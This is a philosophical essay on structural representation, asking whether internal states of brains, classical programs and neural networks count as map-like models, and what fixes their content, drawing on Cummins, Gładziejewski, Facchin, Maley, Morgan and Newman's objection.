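The planner learns about towns by comparing activations. In 1991 the philosopher Chris Swoyer called this kind of reasoning "surrogative reasoning", in which someone reasons directly about one thing to reach conclusions about another with a similar structure. Robert Cummins had already coined the term "S-representation" for a representation that works by sharing structure with what it represents, and had described a simple machine that uses one.

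The machine is a car that has to get through an S-shaped track without hitting the walls. It has no cameras, but it carries a small S-shaped groove with a rudder that moves along it as the car moves forward. When the groove bends, the rudder turns and steers the front wheels. The car gets through because the groove has the same shape as the track.

William Ramsey, who discusses this car in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), thinks cognitive scientists use the word "representation" far too freely. He says anyone who calls an internal state a representation must show how it does a representation's job inside the system. A biologist can justify calling the heart a pump because it moves fluid as ordinary pumps do. Ramsey wants a similar account of how an internal state stands in for something, as a map does. Without one, "representation" is just a label for a part whose workings we could describe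 just as well in other terms. He thinks most detectors fail this test because they merely pass a causal influence along.

Gładziejewski tries to meet this demand with four conditions, which he explains using Cummins's car. First, the representation must correspond in structure to its target, as the groove does to the track. Second, it must guide action through that correspondence, so that some other part of the system, here the steering wheel, works better when the correspondence holds than when it doesn't. If someone bends the groove, the car crashes, and any good explanation of the crash must include the mismatch between groove and track.

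These two conditions are not enough. A key opens a door only if its shape fits the lock, but we wouldn't say that the key represents the lock. So Gładziejewski also requires that the vehicle be able to guide action without causal contact with its target. The groove meets a weak version of this condition, because neither it nor the steering wheel interacts with the track, although the car as a whole is driving along it. To meet a stronger version, the car could carry a miniature car and a set of miniature tracks, and use them to test different grooves before it set off. Craik thought the purpose of models was to try out alternatives in advance, as this car would.

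The last condition is that the system must be able to detect error. Gładziejewski follows Mark Bickhard, who argued that an organism can notice when its actions fail, even though it cannot step outside itself to compare its representations with the world. The car might count the times it bumps into the walls and, after a certain number, stop and choose another groove. Or it could record the miniature car's distance sensor readings in a trial run, compare them with the real car's, and stop if they differ too much.

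Gładziejewski claims that meeting all four conditions is enough to make an internal state a representation, because the state then works like an ordinary street map. He doesn't offer the conditions as a definition of representation. A street map guides travellers because it matches the layout of a town. They can plan with it at home, and they may discover that it is wrong when they get lost.

Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, defend the same four conditions and add that a system that detects an error should be able to correct its model. One of their main examples is the rat's cognitive map. Certain cells in a rat's brain fire when the rat is in particular places, and the strengths of the connections between these cells correspond to the distances between features of the rat's surroundings. The rat appears to use the map to plan routes,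 and the map changes when it turns out to be wrong.

Lee and Calder say that a structural model explains a system's behaviour when the system is carrying out a task, the outcome depends on a part of its mechanism that structurally resembles things relevant to the task, and success depends on how close the resemblance is. The planner with the four towns fits this description but suggests a refinement to the last condition, since its success depended on how well the codes preserved the relations that the task required, not on how close the overall match was.

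Some critics accept that a resemblance like this can cause success but deny that it gives an internal state any content. Lee and Calder reply that calling a rat's map accurate or inaccurate identifies the relation that explains why the rat succeeds or fails, and that we call a hiker's map accurate for the same reason. If the critics prefer to reserve the word "content" for people, Lee and Calder would accept another word, since they think almost everything important to science would stay the same.

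### Generative models

Engineers designed Kelvin's tide predictor, but a brain has to acquire its models some other way. Many researchers now think it learns *generative models*, which capture how causes in the world produce sensory data. A generative model can be run forwards, from a supposed cause to the data it would produce, or in reverse, from data to their most likely cause.

Suppose a driver at night sees a dark patch on the road that could be a puddle or a shadow. Before getting any closer, she thinks there is a probability of 0.2 that it is a puddle and 0.8 that it is a shadow. She also knows that a puddle would glint in the headlights with probability 0.9 and a shadow with probability 0.1. If the patch glints, then by Bayes' rule the probability that it is a puddle is

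$\dfrac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \dfrac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69$

One glint has made an unlikely explanation the more likely one. The driver's conclusion follows from her model of how puddles and shadows look, so she doesn't need a separate "glint means puddle" rule.

On the *predictive coding* theory, the brain constantly uses a generative model to predict incoming sensory signals at many levels of detail. It compares its predictions with the signals it receives, and revises its hypotheses about their causes when the two don't match. Gładziejewski argues that such models meet his conditions, though he admits some difficulties of interpretation. The hidden variables in the model correspond to causes in the world, and its predictions are good only if the variables depend on each other as the causes do. The brain uses the model to recognise things and control action.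 Because the predictions come before the signals, the model can work at least briefly without sensory input, and if the same model produces mental imagery, it can also work when its target is absent. The brain can detect errors from the mismatch between prediction and signal.

He makes a similar case for Rick Grush's theory that the brain contains an "emulator" of the body. The emulator receives a copy of a movement command and predicts the resulting sensory feedback. This prediction can guide a fast movement before the actual feedback arrives. The emulator can also run on its own when someone only imagines moving. Both theories fit the four conditions, but that doesn't show that either is true of the brain.

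For Williams, the structure that a mental model shares with the world is mainly the network of causal and statistical relations among things in the body and the environment. The definition of a structure-preserving map still applies, but the internal relation is now "a change in this variable changes that one", and the external relation is "a change in this condition causes a change in that one". Knowing the layout of a town helps people find their way, but to predict what will happen if the bridge is closed, they also need to know how traffic behaves.

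Prediction alone doesn't require this much structure. A dog that has often heard a bell before meals learns to expect food when it hears the bell. Williams thinks it would be misleading to call this a small-scale model of the world, since the dog has only become sensitive to a correlation. He reads Craik as concerned with a more flexible ability, which he calls *counterfactual competence*. A system with this ability can predict the results of actions that neither it nor anyone else has tried.

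One reason to want a model of causes is that it can predict the effects of actions never observed before. When air pressure drops, a barometer's needle falls, and a storm often follows. Someone who had learned only the correlation between needle and storm could use it to decide when to take an umbrella, but might also expect to prevent the storm by holding the needle up. Someone with a model in which low pressure causes both could work out that this would fail, without ever having seen anyone interfere with a barometer. But a generative model can fit the observed data well and still have the causes wrong, because different arrangements of causes can produce the same correlations.

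### Facchin's objection

Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, argues that Gładziejewski's four conditions don't meet Ramsey's demand. Some detectors satisfy all four, and Facchin agrees with Ramsey that detectors don't do a representation's job.

Facchin starts with the metal strip in a thermostat, which gets longer as the room gets warmer, so the order of its lengths matches the order of the temperatures. Defenders of structural models reply that the thermostat doesn't use this order. If the lengths were scrambled, but each temperature still produced its own length and each length still triggered the right response, the thermostat would work as well as before. Facchin answers that the order in time can't be scrambled without causing errors. If the strip's sequence of states doesn't match the temperature's, the strip will sometimes be in the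 wrong state, and the furnace will switch on or off at the wrong moment.

The remaining conditions seem harder for a detector to satisfy, since detectors usually work by contact with what they detect. Facchin offers counterexamples from robotics. One robot had to track a moving target, and when the target was out of sight, noise circulating through a touch-sensitive unit made the robot turn to look for it. In another, networks of simple detectors compared the robot's sensor readings with those expected from its other senses, and the mismatch drove its motors. This robot learned to find a reward in a T-shaped maze, and Facchin argues that its detectors met all four conditions together.

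Facchin's most vivid example is an imaginary smoke alarm. It hangs on the ceiling and detects ordinary smoke, but it can't sense the heavy fumes that some fires give off, which stay near the floor after the fire is out. An engineer therefore adds a capacitor, which stores charge for as long as the detector senses a fire. A longer fire produces more fumes and more charge, so when the fire is out the capacitor can keep the alarm ringing for about as long as the fumes remain. The engineer also adds a timer that silences the alarm if a separate heat sensor finds no sign of a fire. The capacitor's charge now matches the level of the fumes over time, guides the alarm without any contact with the fumes, and is part of a system that can detect false alarms. Yet Facchin thinks the capacitor is obviously just a battery.

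Lee and Calder offer several replies. There might be a fifth condition that separates models from detectors, although they admit that nobody has proposed one. The four conditions might need a more precise statement, or they might come in degrees, so that a rat's map meets them far more fully than a thermostat does. Or perhaps some detectors really are representations. They point out that conceding this wouldn't make the notion trivial, because Facchin had to add a good deal to an ordinary detector to get his examples.

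The more precise version looks the most promising. The example of the four towns suggests how it might go: a system exploits a structural match only if some process in it works on the relations among the vehicle's parts or states. The planner compares one code with another, so its procedure uses the relation between them, whereas the thermostat never compares one length of the strip with another. The thermostat's states do have to occur in the right order, but only because each has to occur at the right time, and the order adds nothing beyond that. This account would also exclude another of Facchin's examples, the firing pin of a gun, because nothing in the gun compares one position of the pin with another. The firing pin otherwise seems to satisfy Lee and Calder's description of when a structural model explains success, since the gun works reliably only if the position of the pin corresponds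 to the position of the trigger.

The capacitor is a less clear case. Craik's natural examples of processes that parallel each other include the emptying of a pool and the loss of charge from a cat's electrified fur, and he says that nature mostly lacks the sensors and connections to put such parallels to use. The smoke alarm has both, so he could reasonably have called its capacitor a very simple model of the fumes. But the timer only silences the alarm without correcting the charge, so the capacitor fails the condition on error if that condition includes correction, as it does for Lee and Calder. The maze robot is harder to exclude because its networks compare one internal state with another, and it may be best to accept that it contains a simple structural model.

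## Whether classical programs and neural networks both contain structural models

Pulleys can model a tide, a groove in a toy car can model a track, and connections between cells can model a rat's surroundings, so it seems to matter little what a structural model is made of. A classical program applies rules to structured symbols, while a connectionist network passes numbers through learned weights. Perhaps these are likewise just two ways of building a model, and the difference between them doesn't settle whether a system has one.

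The claim is better put as saying that classical programs and neural networks can both contain an internal structure whose relations match relations in a target, and can use it because of the match. Not every system needs such a structure, for example a program that prints "hello" or a single unit that switches on when a picture is bright. Philosophers disagree even about this limited claim. Facchin reports in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* that some find structural models in classical programs, while others think these programs represent only by symbols. Some also find structural models in networks, while others think networks are merely wired up to respond to particular stimuli.

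### Newell's representation law

In 1990 Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a "representation law" that fits classical programs well. Let $X$ be a situation and $T$ something that happens to it. The law is

$\text{decode}(\text{encode}(T)(\text{encode}(X))) = T(X)$

The right-hand side is the situation that results when $T$ happens to $X$ in the world. On the left, the system encodes the situation, applies an internal operation that corresponds to $T$, and decodes the result. If the two sides agree, the system has correctly predicted what would happen. The equation essentially restates Craik's three steps.

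A chess program might encode the board as a list of 64 entries, one for each square. When a player moves a knight from g1 to f3, the program clears the entry for g1 and writes "white knight" in the entry for f3. If it then prints the list as a diagram, the diagram matches the board on the table. The program can also update the list for moves that nobody has made, which lets it look several moves ahead.

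A route planner works in a similar way. Suppose it stores travel times of 4 minutes from the station to the bridge, 3 from the bridge to the church, and 12 from the station to the church by the ring road. The fastest route from the station to the church takes 7 minutes. To predict the effect of closing the bridge, the planner deletes the bridge, searches again, and gets 12 minutes. But if the diverted traffic clogs the ring road, the real journey may take 18 minutes. The law then fails here, though it may still hold for closing a quiet street. So a program models its target only for a certain range of changes.

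Newell thought there were two ways to satisfy the law. An engineer can look for a material that already behaves as the target does, but she then needs a different material for each new target. Or she can take a stable, neutral medium, such as computer memory, and compose whatever operations the law requires. Newell called the switch to a neutral medium "the great move". On this account, symbols are a means of building models rather than an alternative to them.

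Cummins had proposed a similar account in 1989, which Facchin illustrates with a shop's stock. If the program's state stands for 12 shirts and the input for 5 sales, subtraction takes the program to a state that stands for the 7 shirts left. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, objects that this notion of structure is far too weak. If one pattern of firing in the right side of your brain represents the word "apple", and a completely different pattern in the left side represents "apples", the process that leads from the first to the second maps onto forming a plural. It would therefore count as a simulation, as would any process that represents anything that changes.

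The objection also applies to Newell's law. A program could satisfy the law for noughts and crosses with a table that lists the next position for every position and move, and the labels for the positions could be arbitrary. For chess, however, the table would need more than $10^{40}$ entries, so a real program has to calculate the new position from the parts of the old one. The program stores a separate entry for each square and uses the same operation to move a knight wherever it stands. Satisfying the law is most informative when a system does it this way, because the system must then be using relations among the parts of its representation.

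### Scale models made of symbols

It still isn't obvious why the chess program's list should count as a model, since the sentence "there is a white knight on f3" would record the same fact as an entry in the list. The philosopher Jonathan Waskan approaches this through the *frame problem*, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence. A system considering an action has to work out what the action will change and what will stay the same, without checking everything it knows.

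Suppose a ball is in a box on a cart. If someone pushes the cart into the next room, the ball goes too, unless the box catches on the door frame and falls off, or has a hole in it. A system that reasons with sentences seems to need a rule for each of these cases, and more rules for the exceptions. But someone with a miniature cart, box and ball can push the cart and look. The miniature works for many changes its maker never thought about.

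Waskan argues that a digital computer can contain a structural model, even though at the level of machine code it only applies rules to symbols. To find out how a beam will bend, engineers divide it into thousands of small elements, store the position and stiffness of each, and have a computer repeatedly calculate how the elements push and pull on their neighbours. At a higher level of description, the computer then contains a structure that bends like a beam. No programmer has written a rule about what happens when a weight hangs from the far end. The result follows from the arrangement of the elements, as it would with a wooden scale model.

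Waskan thinks that nothing else we know of could explain how people foresee the effects of so many different changes. The example only partly supports this strong conclusion, because the programmer had to write explicit rules for how neighbouring elements affect each other. But the argument removes a reason for denying that programs have models. If an engineer changes the stiffness of one element, the simulation will make new predictions for every load, whereas if the program had only a list of sentences about loads, she would have to rewrite them one by one. The two programs differ in this way even though both are symbols and rules at the lower level.

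### A network that remembers where the eyes are

Research on eye movements provides a good example of a model in a neural network. Morgan (2013) takes the example from the philosopher Oron Shagrir in *Representations gone mental*. To turn the eyes, the brain sends a brief command that specifies how fast they should move. When the command ends, the muscles still need a steady signal, or the eyes will drift back to the centre. So the brain must add up the commands and store the total.

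In the models that Shagrir discusses, the cells that do this excite each other, so their activity keeps going once something has set it off. The joint activity of the cells can settle at any point along a line in their activation space. Each point corresponds to a position of the eyes, and a command pushes the activity along the line. A single unit with a connection back to itself is enough to show the idea:

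$a_{\text{new}} = w\,a_{\text{old}} + v$

Here $a$ is the unit's activation, $w$ is the weight of its connection to itself, and $v$ is the command. Suppose $w$ is 1, and each 1.0 of activation corresponds to 10 degrees to the right. The eyes start at the centre, so $a$ is 0. A command of 2 takes the activation to 2, and the eyes turn 20 degrees to the right. With no further command, the activation stays at 2 and the eyes stay still. A command of −0.5 then brings them to 15 degrees. If $w$ were 0.9, the activation would fall from 2 to 1.8 and then to 1.62, and the eyes would drift.

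This network satisfies Newell's law. When the eyes turn 5 degrees to the left from 20 degrees, the network goes from 2 to 1.5 by adding −0.5. A classical program could do the same sum with numerals. The order of the network's states also matters. If someone shuffled them so that neighbouring points on the line went with unrelated eye positions, and then rewired each state to the right muscle signal, the eyes could still hold any position, but the next command would send them to the wrong place. A thermostat would still work after an equivalent shuffle of its strip's states.

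Morgan points out that neuroscientists use networks of the same general kind to explain a wide range of abilities, and that emulators like Grush's are standard in research on motor control.

### Distances in activation space

Other philosophers make a much more general claim about networks. Paul and Patricia Churchland hold that when a network has learned to sort things into categories, the distances between its clusters of activations are "collectively and literally isomorphic" (quoted by Morgan) with the objective similarities between the categories. A network would put cats closer to dogs than to lorries, for example, because cats are more like dogs. O'Brien and Opie, whose definition of a partial match Gładziejewski adopted, think that this sort of resemblance explains how networks compute in general. They also suggest that it plays no part in classical programs, since a symbol doesn't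 resemble what it stands for. Morgan replies that they are looking for the wrong kind of resemblance, since Kelvin's tide predictor modelled the tides without looking like them.

In the 1990s Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that if a concept is a position in activation space, as the Churchlands held, it is hard to explain how two people, or two networks, could have the same concept. A layer of three units and a layer of ten define different spaces, with no positions in common. Even when two layers are the same size, their units may represent quite different things.

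Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered with an experiment in 2000. They trained small networks to sort colours into categories, using measurements of the light that colour samples reflect. Different networks received these measurements in different codes, so the same sample could produce very different input numbers. They also varied the number of units in the middle layer. To compare networks, they used the distances between activations rather than the activations' positions. They measured the distance for every pair of samples in each network, then checked how well these distances correlated with those in another network.

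For example, suppose a network with two middle units puts red at (0, 0), orange at (0.3, 0.4) and yellow at (0.6, 0.8), and a network with three middle units puts them at (0, 0, 0), (0.1, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4).

| Pair | Distance with two units | Distance with three units |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Orange and yellow | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Red and yellow | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The positions aren't comparable, but the distances are proportional, so they correlate perfectly. Laakso and Cottrell found that networks with different codes and different numbers of units often had highly, but not perfectly, correlated distances.

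This is a good way to compare two networks, but it is weaker evidence for the Churchlands' claim about the world. Networks that learn from the same samples and category labels might agree because of the labels. The experiment also doesn't show that either network uses the distances, which might be a by-product of training.

Nicholas Shea distinguishes "organized" representations from structural ones. Representations are organized when similar vehicles stand for similar contents, as when similar firing rates stand for similar numbers of items. This can make processing much easier. Addition, for instance, becomes a simple operation on firing rates. But organization is not enough for structural representation, which requires a relation between vehicles to represent a relation between things. Shea might deny that the eye network contains a structural representation, since addition is roughly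 all it does. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* explains that the psychologist C. R. Gallistel has a looser definition, on which the relation between vehicles has to mirror a relation in the world but needn't have a content of its own. The looser definition seems better for the present purpose, provided that the system also uses the relation, because a toy car gets round its track whether or not any bend in its groove represents a bend.

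In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory looks for operations in transformers that use such relations. A transformer turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. A component called an attention head compares these lists by multiplying numbers in the same position and adding up the products. For example, comparing (1, 2) with (3, 1) gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. These sums determine how much the processing of one word draws on each of the others, so relations between these vehicles clearly affect the computation. Mallory contrasts this with older recurrent networks, which compress all the text processed so far into a single list and have no operation for comparing lists.

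The contrast may be too sharp, because the eye network is recurrent and uses relations between its states by moving from one to the next. Mallory's general point is still a good one. The same network can contain arbitrary labels, such as the ID numbers of words, as well as activations whose distances mirror something and activations whose distances the network uses in its computation. Attention lets a network exploit a structural match but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

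### Ramsey's detectors

William Ramsey holds that something is a representation only if it functions as one. He thinks classical theories posit structural models, and one of his examples is SHRDLU, a program from the early 1970s that answered questions about a table of simulated blocks. But he thinks connectionist (neural network) theories mostly posit detectors, which he doesn't count as representations. If those theories prevail, he expects cognitive science to return to a kind of behaviourism, even if scientists keep using the word "representation".

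Morgan illustrates Ramsey's complaint with the infrared sensor in an automatic tap, which does the same job as the handle on an ordinary one. Fred Dretske had proposed a stricter account, in which a state represents a condition if evolution or learning has recruited the state to control behaviour because it responds to that condition. Ramsey thinks this still isn't enough. Someone who plants a tree to shade a bench in the afternoon relies on the link between the shadow and the sun's position, but she wants shade, not information about the sun.

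In Morgan's view, this shows only that responding to something isn't sufficient for representing it. Fruit flies have neurons that respond to temperature and help them stay cool, but the flies could also be using these neurons to find out where the heat is. And a unit may only look like a detector. In 1988 Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained a network to work out the curvature of surfaces from their shading. Some of its units responded to images much as "edge detectors" in the visual cortex do, but when the researchers examined how those units affected the rest of the network, they found that the units were extracting curvature.

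Ramsey's account also leaves out much of what connectionists have proposed. In 1986, for example, David Rumelhart and colleagues described what they called a mental model, a network that takes an intended action as input and predicts "what would happen if we did that".

Morgan's main and more radical argument is that detectors and structural models are the same thing. On Gallistel's account of structural representation, which Morgan considers the best, a representation matches the structure of its target, changes in the target cause changes in the representation, and the representation guides behaviour towards the target. Morgan argues that any detector that satisfies Dretske's account also meets these conditions, because its states match the states of the thing it detects. An oil warning light has only two states and a fuel gauge has many, but both are measuring instruments.

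Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro reach a similar conclusion with the example of a spring scale, which Maley discusses. If the spring stretches smoothly as the load gets heavier, the scale is clearly a structural representation of weight. It remains one if the spring moves in steps of one gram, two grams, or any larger amount. With steps of 100 kilograms and a maximum load of less than 200, the scale can only show whether the load weighs at least 100 kilograms. It has become a detector, but it never seemed to stop being a structural representation as the steps grew.

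Maley accepts this for some detectors but not all. A supermarket conveyor belt has to stop when a carton of milk reaches the end. It could use a beam of light that the carton interrupts, or a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest object. An engineer could give the distance sensor finer settings, since distance comes in degrees, but couldn't do this with the beam, because a carton is either present or absent. Maley therefore counts the distance sensor as a very coarse structural representation, but not the beam.

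But it seems odd for a device's status to depend on how somebody might have improved it. A better reason for the same verdict is that the distance sensor, unlike the beam or the strip in a thermostat, compares its reading with a stored threshold, and so makes some use of relations among its states. Morgan says that having more states makes a representation more expressive but not more of a representation. That may be true, but detectors and structural models could still differ in something other than the number of states.

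### Plants that keep time

If Morgan is right, even plants have structural representations. The plant *Lavatera cretica* turns its leaves at night to face where the sun will rise, and it can keep doing so for several days without sunlight. An internal clock with a cycle of about 24 hours controls the movement, and daylight keeps the clock synchronized with the Earth's rotation. A Somalian cavefish whose ancestors lived in the dark for millions of years has a clock with a 47-hour cycle. This clock helps regulate the fish's metabolism, but Morgan doesn't count it as a representation because it doesn't respond to anything outside the fish.

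The plant's clock meets the standard of using relations better than the oil light does. In the dark, each state of the clock leads to the next, and after six hours the clock is in the state that corresponds to the sun's new position. The plant therefore satisfies Newell's law for one kind of change, the passage of time. It can't work out what would happen if the day were longer, so it has very little of the flexibility that interested Craik.

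Many people who write about structural models are thinking of memory, planning and imagination. Morgan concludes that the notion of a structural model can't explain what is special about these abilities, because plants have such models and don't have minds. He also rejects the suggestion that a model is mental if it works without contact with its target, since the plants' models do that too. If he is right, someone who finds a structural model in a program or a network has learned something about how the system works, but hasn't yet found anything distinctively mental.

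### Whether a network's generative model mirrors its target

The generative models of predictive coding were among the best candidates for structural models in the brain, and neural networks can implement them too. Facchin argues in *Are generative models structural representations?* that the only real argument for treating them as structural, Gładziejewski's, fails. Gładziejewski's definition requires the concrete vehicle itself to match the target, so anyone who knows the rule for pairing them should be able to say which part of the target each part of the vehicle corresponds to.

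This requirement is easy to overlook because scientists usually present a generative model as equations or a diagram. A diagram with an arrow from "low pressure" to "storm" mirrors the causes of storms, but a network could make all the same predictions without having one part for pressure, another for storms and a connection from one to the other. In a typical trained network, each weight affects the response to many different inputs, so there may be no way to match single weights to single causes.

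Facchin concludes that nobody has yet given an adequate reason to think that generative models are structural representations, which is weaker than saying that they aren't. The eye network suggests what a good reason might look like. Its memory of eye position depends on the joint activity of many cells, but that activity is still concrete. A researcher could record it, match its states to eye positions, and push it along the line to see whether the eyes follow. Finding vehicles of this kind in a network that predicts the weather would be much harder, and accurate forecasts wouldn't show that they exist.

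### What Maley's view implies for digital programs

In *Structural and Analog Representation*, Maley argues that structural representations are simply analog representations. In an analog representation, some magnitude of the representation increases as the represented quantity increases, or at least never decreases. A column of liquid 74 centimetres high is taller than one of 73 centimetres, whereas the digits "74" are just a different pattern from "73". On Maley's view, a map is more complicated than a thermometer only because it has more dimensions.

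This account also offers an answer to a worry about comparing programs and networks. Facchin distinguishes four things that philosophers call structural representations: single map-like objects, computational simulations, ordered sets of states such as those of a thermometer, and states that change over time as their targets do. If a program had only a simulation and a network had only an ordered set of states, both would "contain structural models", but in different senses. Maley replies that, apart from simulations, these all belong to one family. For example, an array of thermometers makes a heat map, and a series of photographs makes a video.

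Classical programs seem to offer simulations, so Maley's view could count against the claim that they contain structural models. The problem is their use of numerals, not their discrete steps, since Maley accepts ticking clocks, pixelated photographs and models made of small cubes. In binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so all four digits change when the number goes up by one, whereas only one digit changes between 0 and 8. The physical pattern in memory therefore doesn't grow with the quantity it stands for. A route planner that stored 7 minutes as a row of seven marks would meet Maley's requirement, but real planners don't do this.

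Almost all of today's neural networks run on digital computers, however, where an activation of 0.3 is also a numeral in memory. If this test applied to the hardware, it would rule out structural models in these networks too, and leave them only in brains and special analog machines. Maley doesn't draw this conclusion, and treats language models as systems that researchers still need to investigate. One could avoid the conclusion by applying the test to the values of the activations rather than to how a computer stores them. But then the test must also be applied to the values in programs. The planner adds its travel times and checks which total is smaller, so at the level of values it uses magnitudes just as a network does.

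This wouldn't make every stored number a structural representation. A program that stores telephone numbers never adds them or checks which is larger, so it doesn't use their order. "Apple" and "apples" would still fail the test. *The Structure of Analog Representation* (2023) supports part of this reply. It argues that whether a system is analog depends on the rules for interpreting it, not on the vehicles or contents alone, and that systems can be more or less analog. Mallory would add that an analog format isn't enough. However many dimensions a system's activations have, they form a structural representation only if some operation uses the relations among them.

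The chess program is harder to fit into this account because its entry for f3 contains a label, "white knight", that isn't a magnitude. The positions of the squares fit the account better, because the program finds a knight's possible moves by adding to the row and column numbers. Maley makes a similar point about a "you are here" map, where a marker is either present or absent but the distances between markers match those in the building.

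### Models without any special format

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that something is a model because of its content, not its format. He drew on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Engineers call such a system "model-based" if it represents what is likely to follow from each action, and "model-free" if it has only learned how good each action tends to be. They use the same labels whether the system stores its predictions in a table or in the weights of a network.

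Butlin's view makes it easy to show that programs and networks can both contain models, but it also implies that a list of sentences could contain one, if it included enough entries like "if the bridge is closed, the journey takes 12 minutes". The difference between judgements and models would partly disappear, since a system could have a model that consisted entirely of judgements. Butlin may well be right about how engineers use the word "model", but to explain why one wrong code sends a car astray on several trips, we also need to know how the system stores and uses its information.

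A classical program and a neural network can both contain a structural model, if we describe them at the level of their values and operations, and if some of those operations depend on relations that match relations in the target. The beam simulation and the eye network are both examples. Whether a system uses symbols or weights does not determine whether it contains such a model. Someone can usually find out by reading a classical program's code, but nobody wrote down what a trained network's activations stand for. A match between the distances among those activations and relations in the world is only a reason to look further.

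## What makes a structural model about one thing rather than another

Matches between activations and the world are weak evidence partly because they are easy to find. The codes 0.0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 fit four towns at kilometres 0, 10, 30 and 60 of a road. They fit the dates 1 March, 11 March, 31 March and 30 April equally well, because these fall 0, 10, 30 and 60 days after 1 March. A difference of 0.1 then corresponds to 10 days instead of 10 kilometres. So the match can't explain why a planner that steers a car with these codes seems to have a model of a road and not of a calendar.

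### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman published a general version of this problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we learn only the structure of the physical world through perception, meaning the pattern of relations among things. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about the physical world. If we claim only that some relation with a certain pattern holds among a collection of things, the claim is true of any collection with enough members.

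The proof is short. Let $V$ be a set of internal items with a relation $R$ among them, and let $O$ be any collection of the same size. Pair the members of $V$ with those of $O$ one-to-one, in any way at all, and call the pairing $f$. Then define a relation $S$ on $O$ by the rule

$S(f(x),f(y)) \iff R(x,y)$

This makes $f$ an isomorphism by definition, so the four codes match a teapot, the Moon, Napoleon and the number 9 under a relation invented for the purpose.

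An obvious response is to count only relations that don't depend on such a definition, like distance or order in time. This excludes the teapot and the Moon, but it doesn't exclude the dates, or four towns with the same spacing on a road in another country. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, concludes that an account based on correspondence alone would count any structure as a representation, with no definite content. (He is not the Williams who compared napkin maps with street maps.)

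Resemblance is also symmetric. If the codes resemble the road, the road resembles the codes, but nobody thinks the road represents the codes. Ruyant (2025) reports in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that few if any philosophers treat similarity as sufficient for representation, mainly for this reason. Building on work by Andreas Bartels, he suggests that a model *potentially* represents everything it relevantly resembles, but *actually* represents something only when a user or causal mechanism picks out or produces one of those similarities.

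### What the model is for

Robert Cummins's answer distinguishes a representation's target from its content. In a 1996 book, he held that a representation's content is whatever shares its structure. The codes would then fit the calendar as well as the road, which Cummins doesn't see as a defect. The target depends on the job of the mechanism that uses the representation. For example, a chess program may have a component whose job is to hold the current position. Whatever the program stores there has the current position as its target, even if it shows a different position. In the planner, the component that compares codes has the job of choosing where the car goes, so the codes' target is the road.

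We still need to know what gives a component its job. On Nicholas Shea's account, which Iwan Williams draws on heavily, the system must exploit the correspondence, and its standard of success must come from whatever process made it behave as it does. That process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the behaviour's contribution to keeping the system going. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, and the habit has lasted because most of them were nutritious. So the frog succeeds when it catches food and fails when it catches a pellet, even though the same kind of signal triggers both snaps.

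Suppose engineers trained the planner by rewarding short drives. Training then preserved the codes because they matched distances along the road, and any match with the calendar played no part. On Shea's account, the codes are therefore about the towns. If the engineers had instead trained an identical network to schedule repairs, rewarding it for finding the nearest free date, the same numbers in the same units would have been about dates.

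This is probably the right kind of answer, but a history may not distinguish between things that always went together. If fuel use on this road is proportional to distance, every reward for a short drive was also a reward for using little fuel. The engineers can check which of the two their reward measured, but natural selection leaves no such record. Oddly, the account also implies that if a perfect copy of the trained planner came together by chance, its codes would at first represent nothing, even though it would drive the car just as well. It would have no standard of success, and its codes could acquire content only once its own successful trips had helped to keep it in service.

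### Whether guiding action is enough

The planner's job largely determines what the model is about, so the correspondence may be unnecessary. Michael Anderson and Gregg Rosenberg hold that an inner state represents a thing if the system standardly uses states of that type to guide its actions with respect to that thing. Mark Bickhard has a similar theory. This approach rules out the calendar as what the model represents, because the car does nothing with respect to dates.

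Gładziejewski, in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, objects that such theories count too many things as representations. He imagines three people crossing a city they don't know. One follows a local, another follows a trail of red balls that happens to lead to the right place, and the third uses a map. Something guides each of them, but only the third is directly using a representation. Her success depends on how well the map matches the streets, so redrawing it to match them less well would make her do worse. Gładziejewski therefore wants a two-factor theory, in which a representation guides action and succeeds in doing so because of its structural similarity to what it represents.

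He also gives a real example, Randall Beer's simulated creature, which evolved to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. A small neural network controls its movements. Beer found no model of the surroundings in this network, and no state that reliably signalled a circle or a diamond. But the network contains patterns of activity that can lead to catching or avoiding, and either action can fail. On Bickhard's theory, these patterns would represent the conditions under which the actions succeed. Gładziejewski thinks that calling them representations only adds a label to an explanation that was already complete.

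A failed action reveals a faulty representation only if a representation was guiding the action. Defenders of such theories would have to assume that representations guide a creature's actions in order to reply that it can discover errors in them by noticing its failures. Gładziejewski imagines two robots that can detect their own failures but have no representations. One corrects its movement immediately. The other adjusts its weights so that it will move differently next time, but postponing the correction doesn't give it a representation.

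We can test this by replacing the planner with a box of four switches. The box sends the car from A to B, from B to A, from C to B, and from D to C. These are the right nearest neighbours, so the box guides the car as well as the planner did. Anderson and Rosenberg would apparently have to say that the switches represent the towns. Gładziejewski would not, because the car's success doesn't depend on any relation among the switches that mirrors the road. His verdict seems right for structural models. The planner can also use the same four codes to find the town furthest from A, but the box would need another switch.

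The codes match the calendar as well as the road, however, so the correspondence explains why they are a model but not which of the two they are a model of. They are a model of the road because the planner uses them to guide a car along it. Gładziejewski presents his theory as an account of what it is to function as a representation, and leaves it to others to explain what fixes content.

### Use without resemblance

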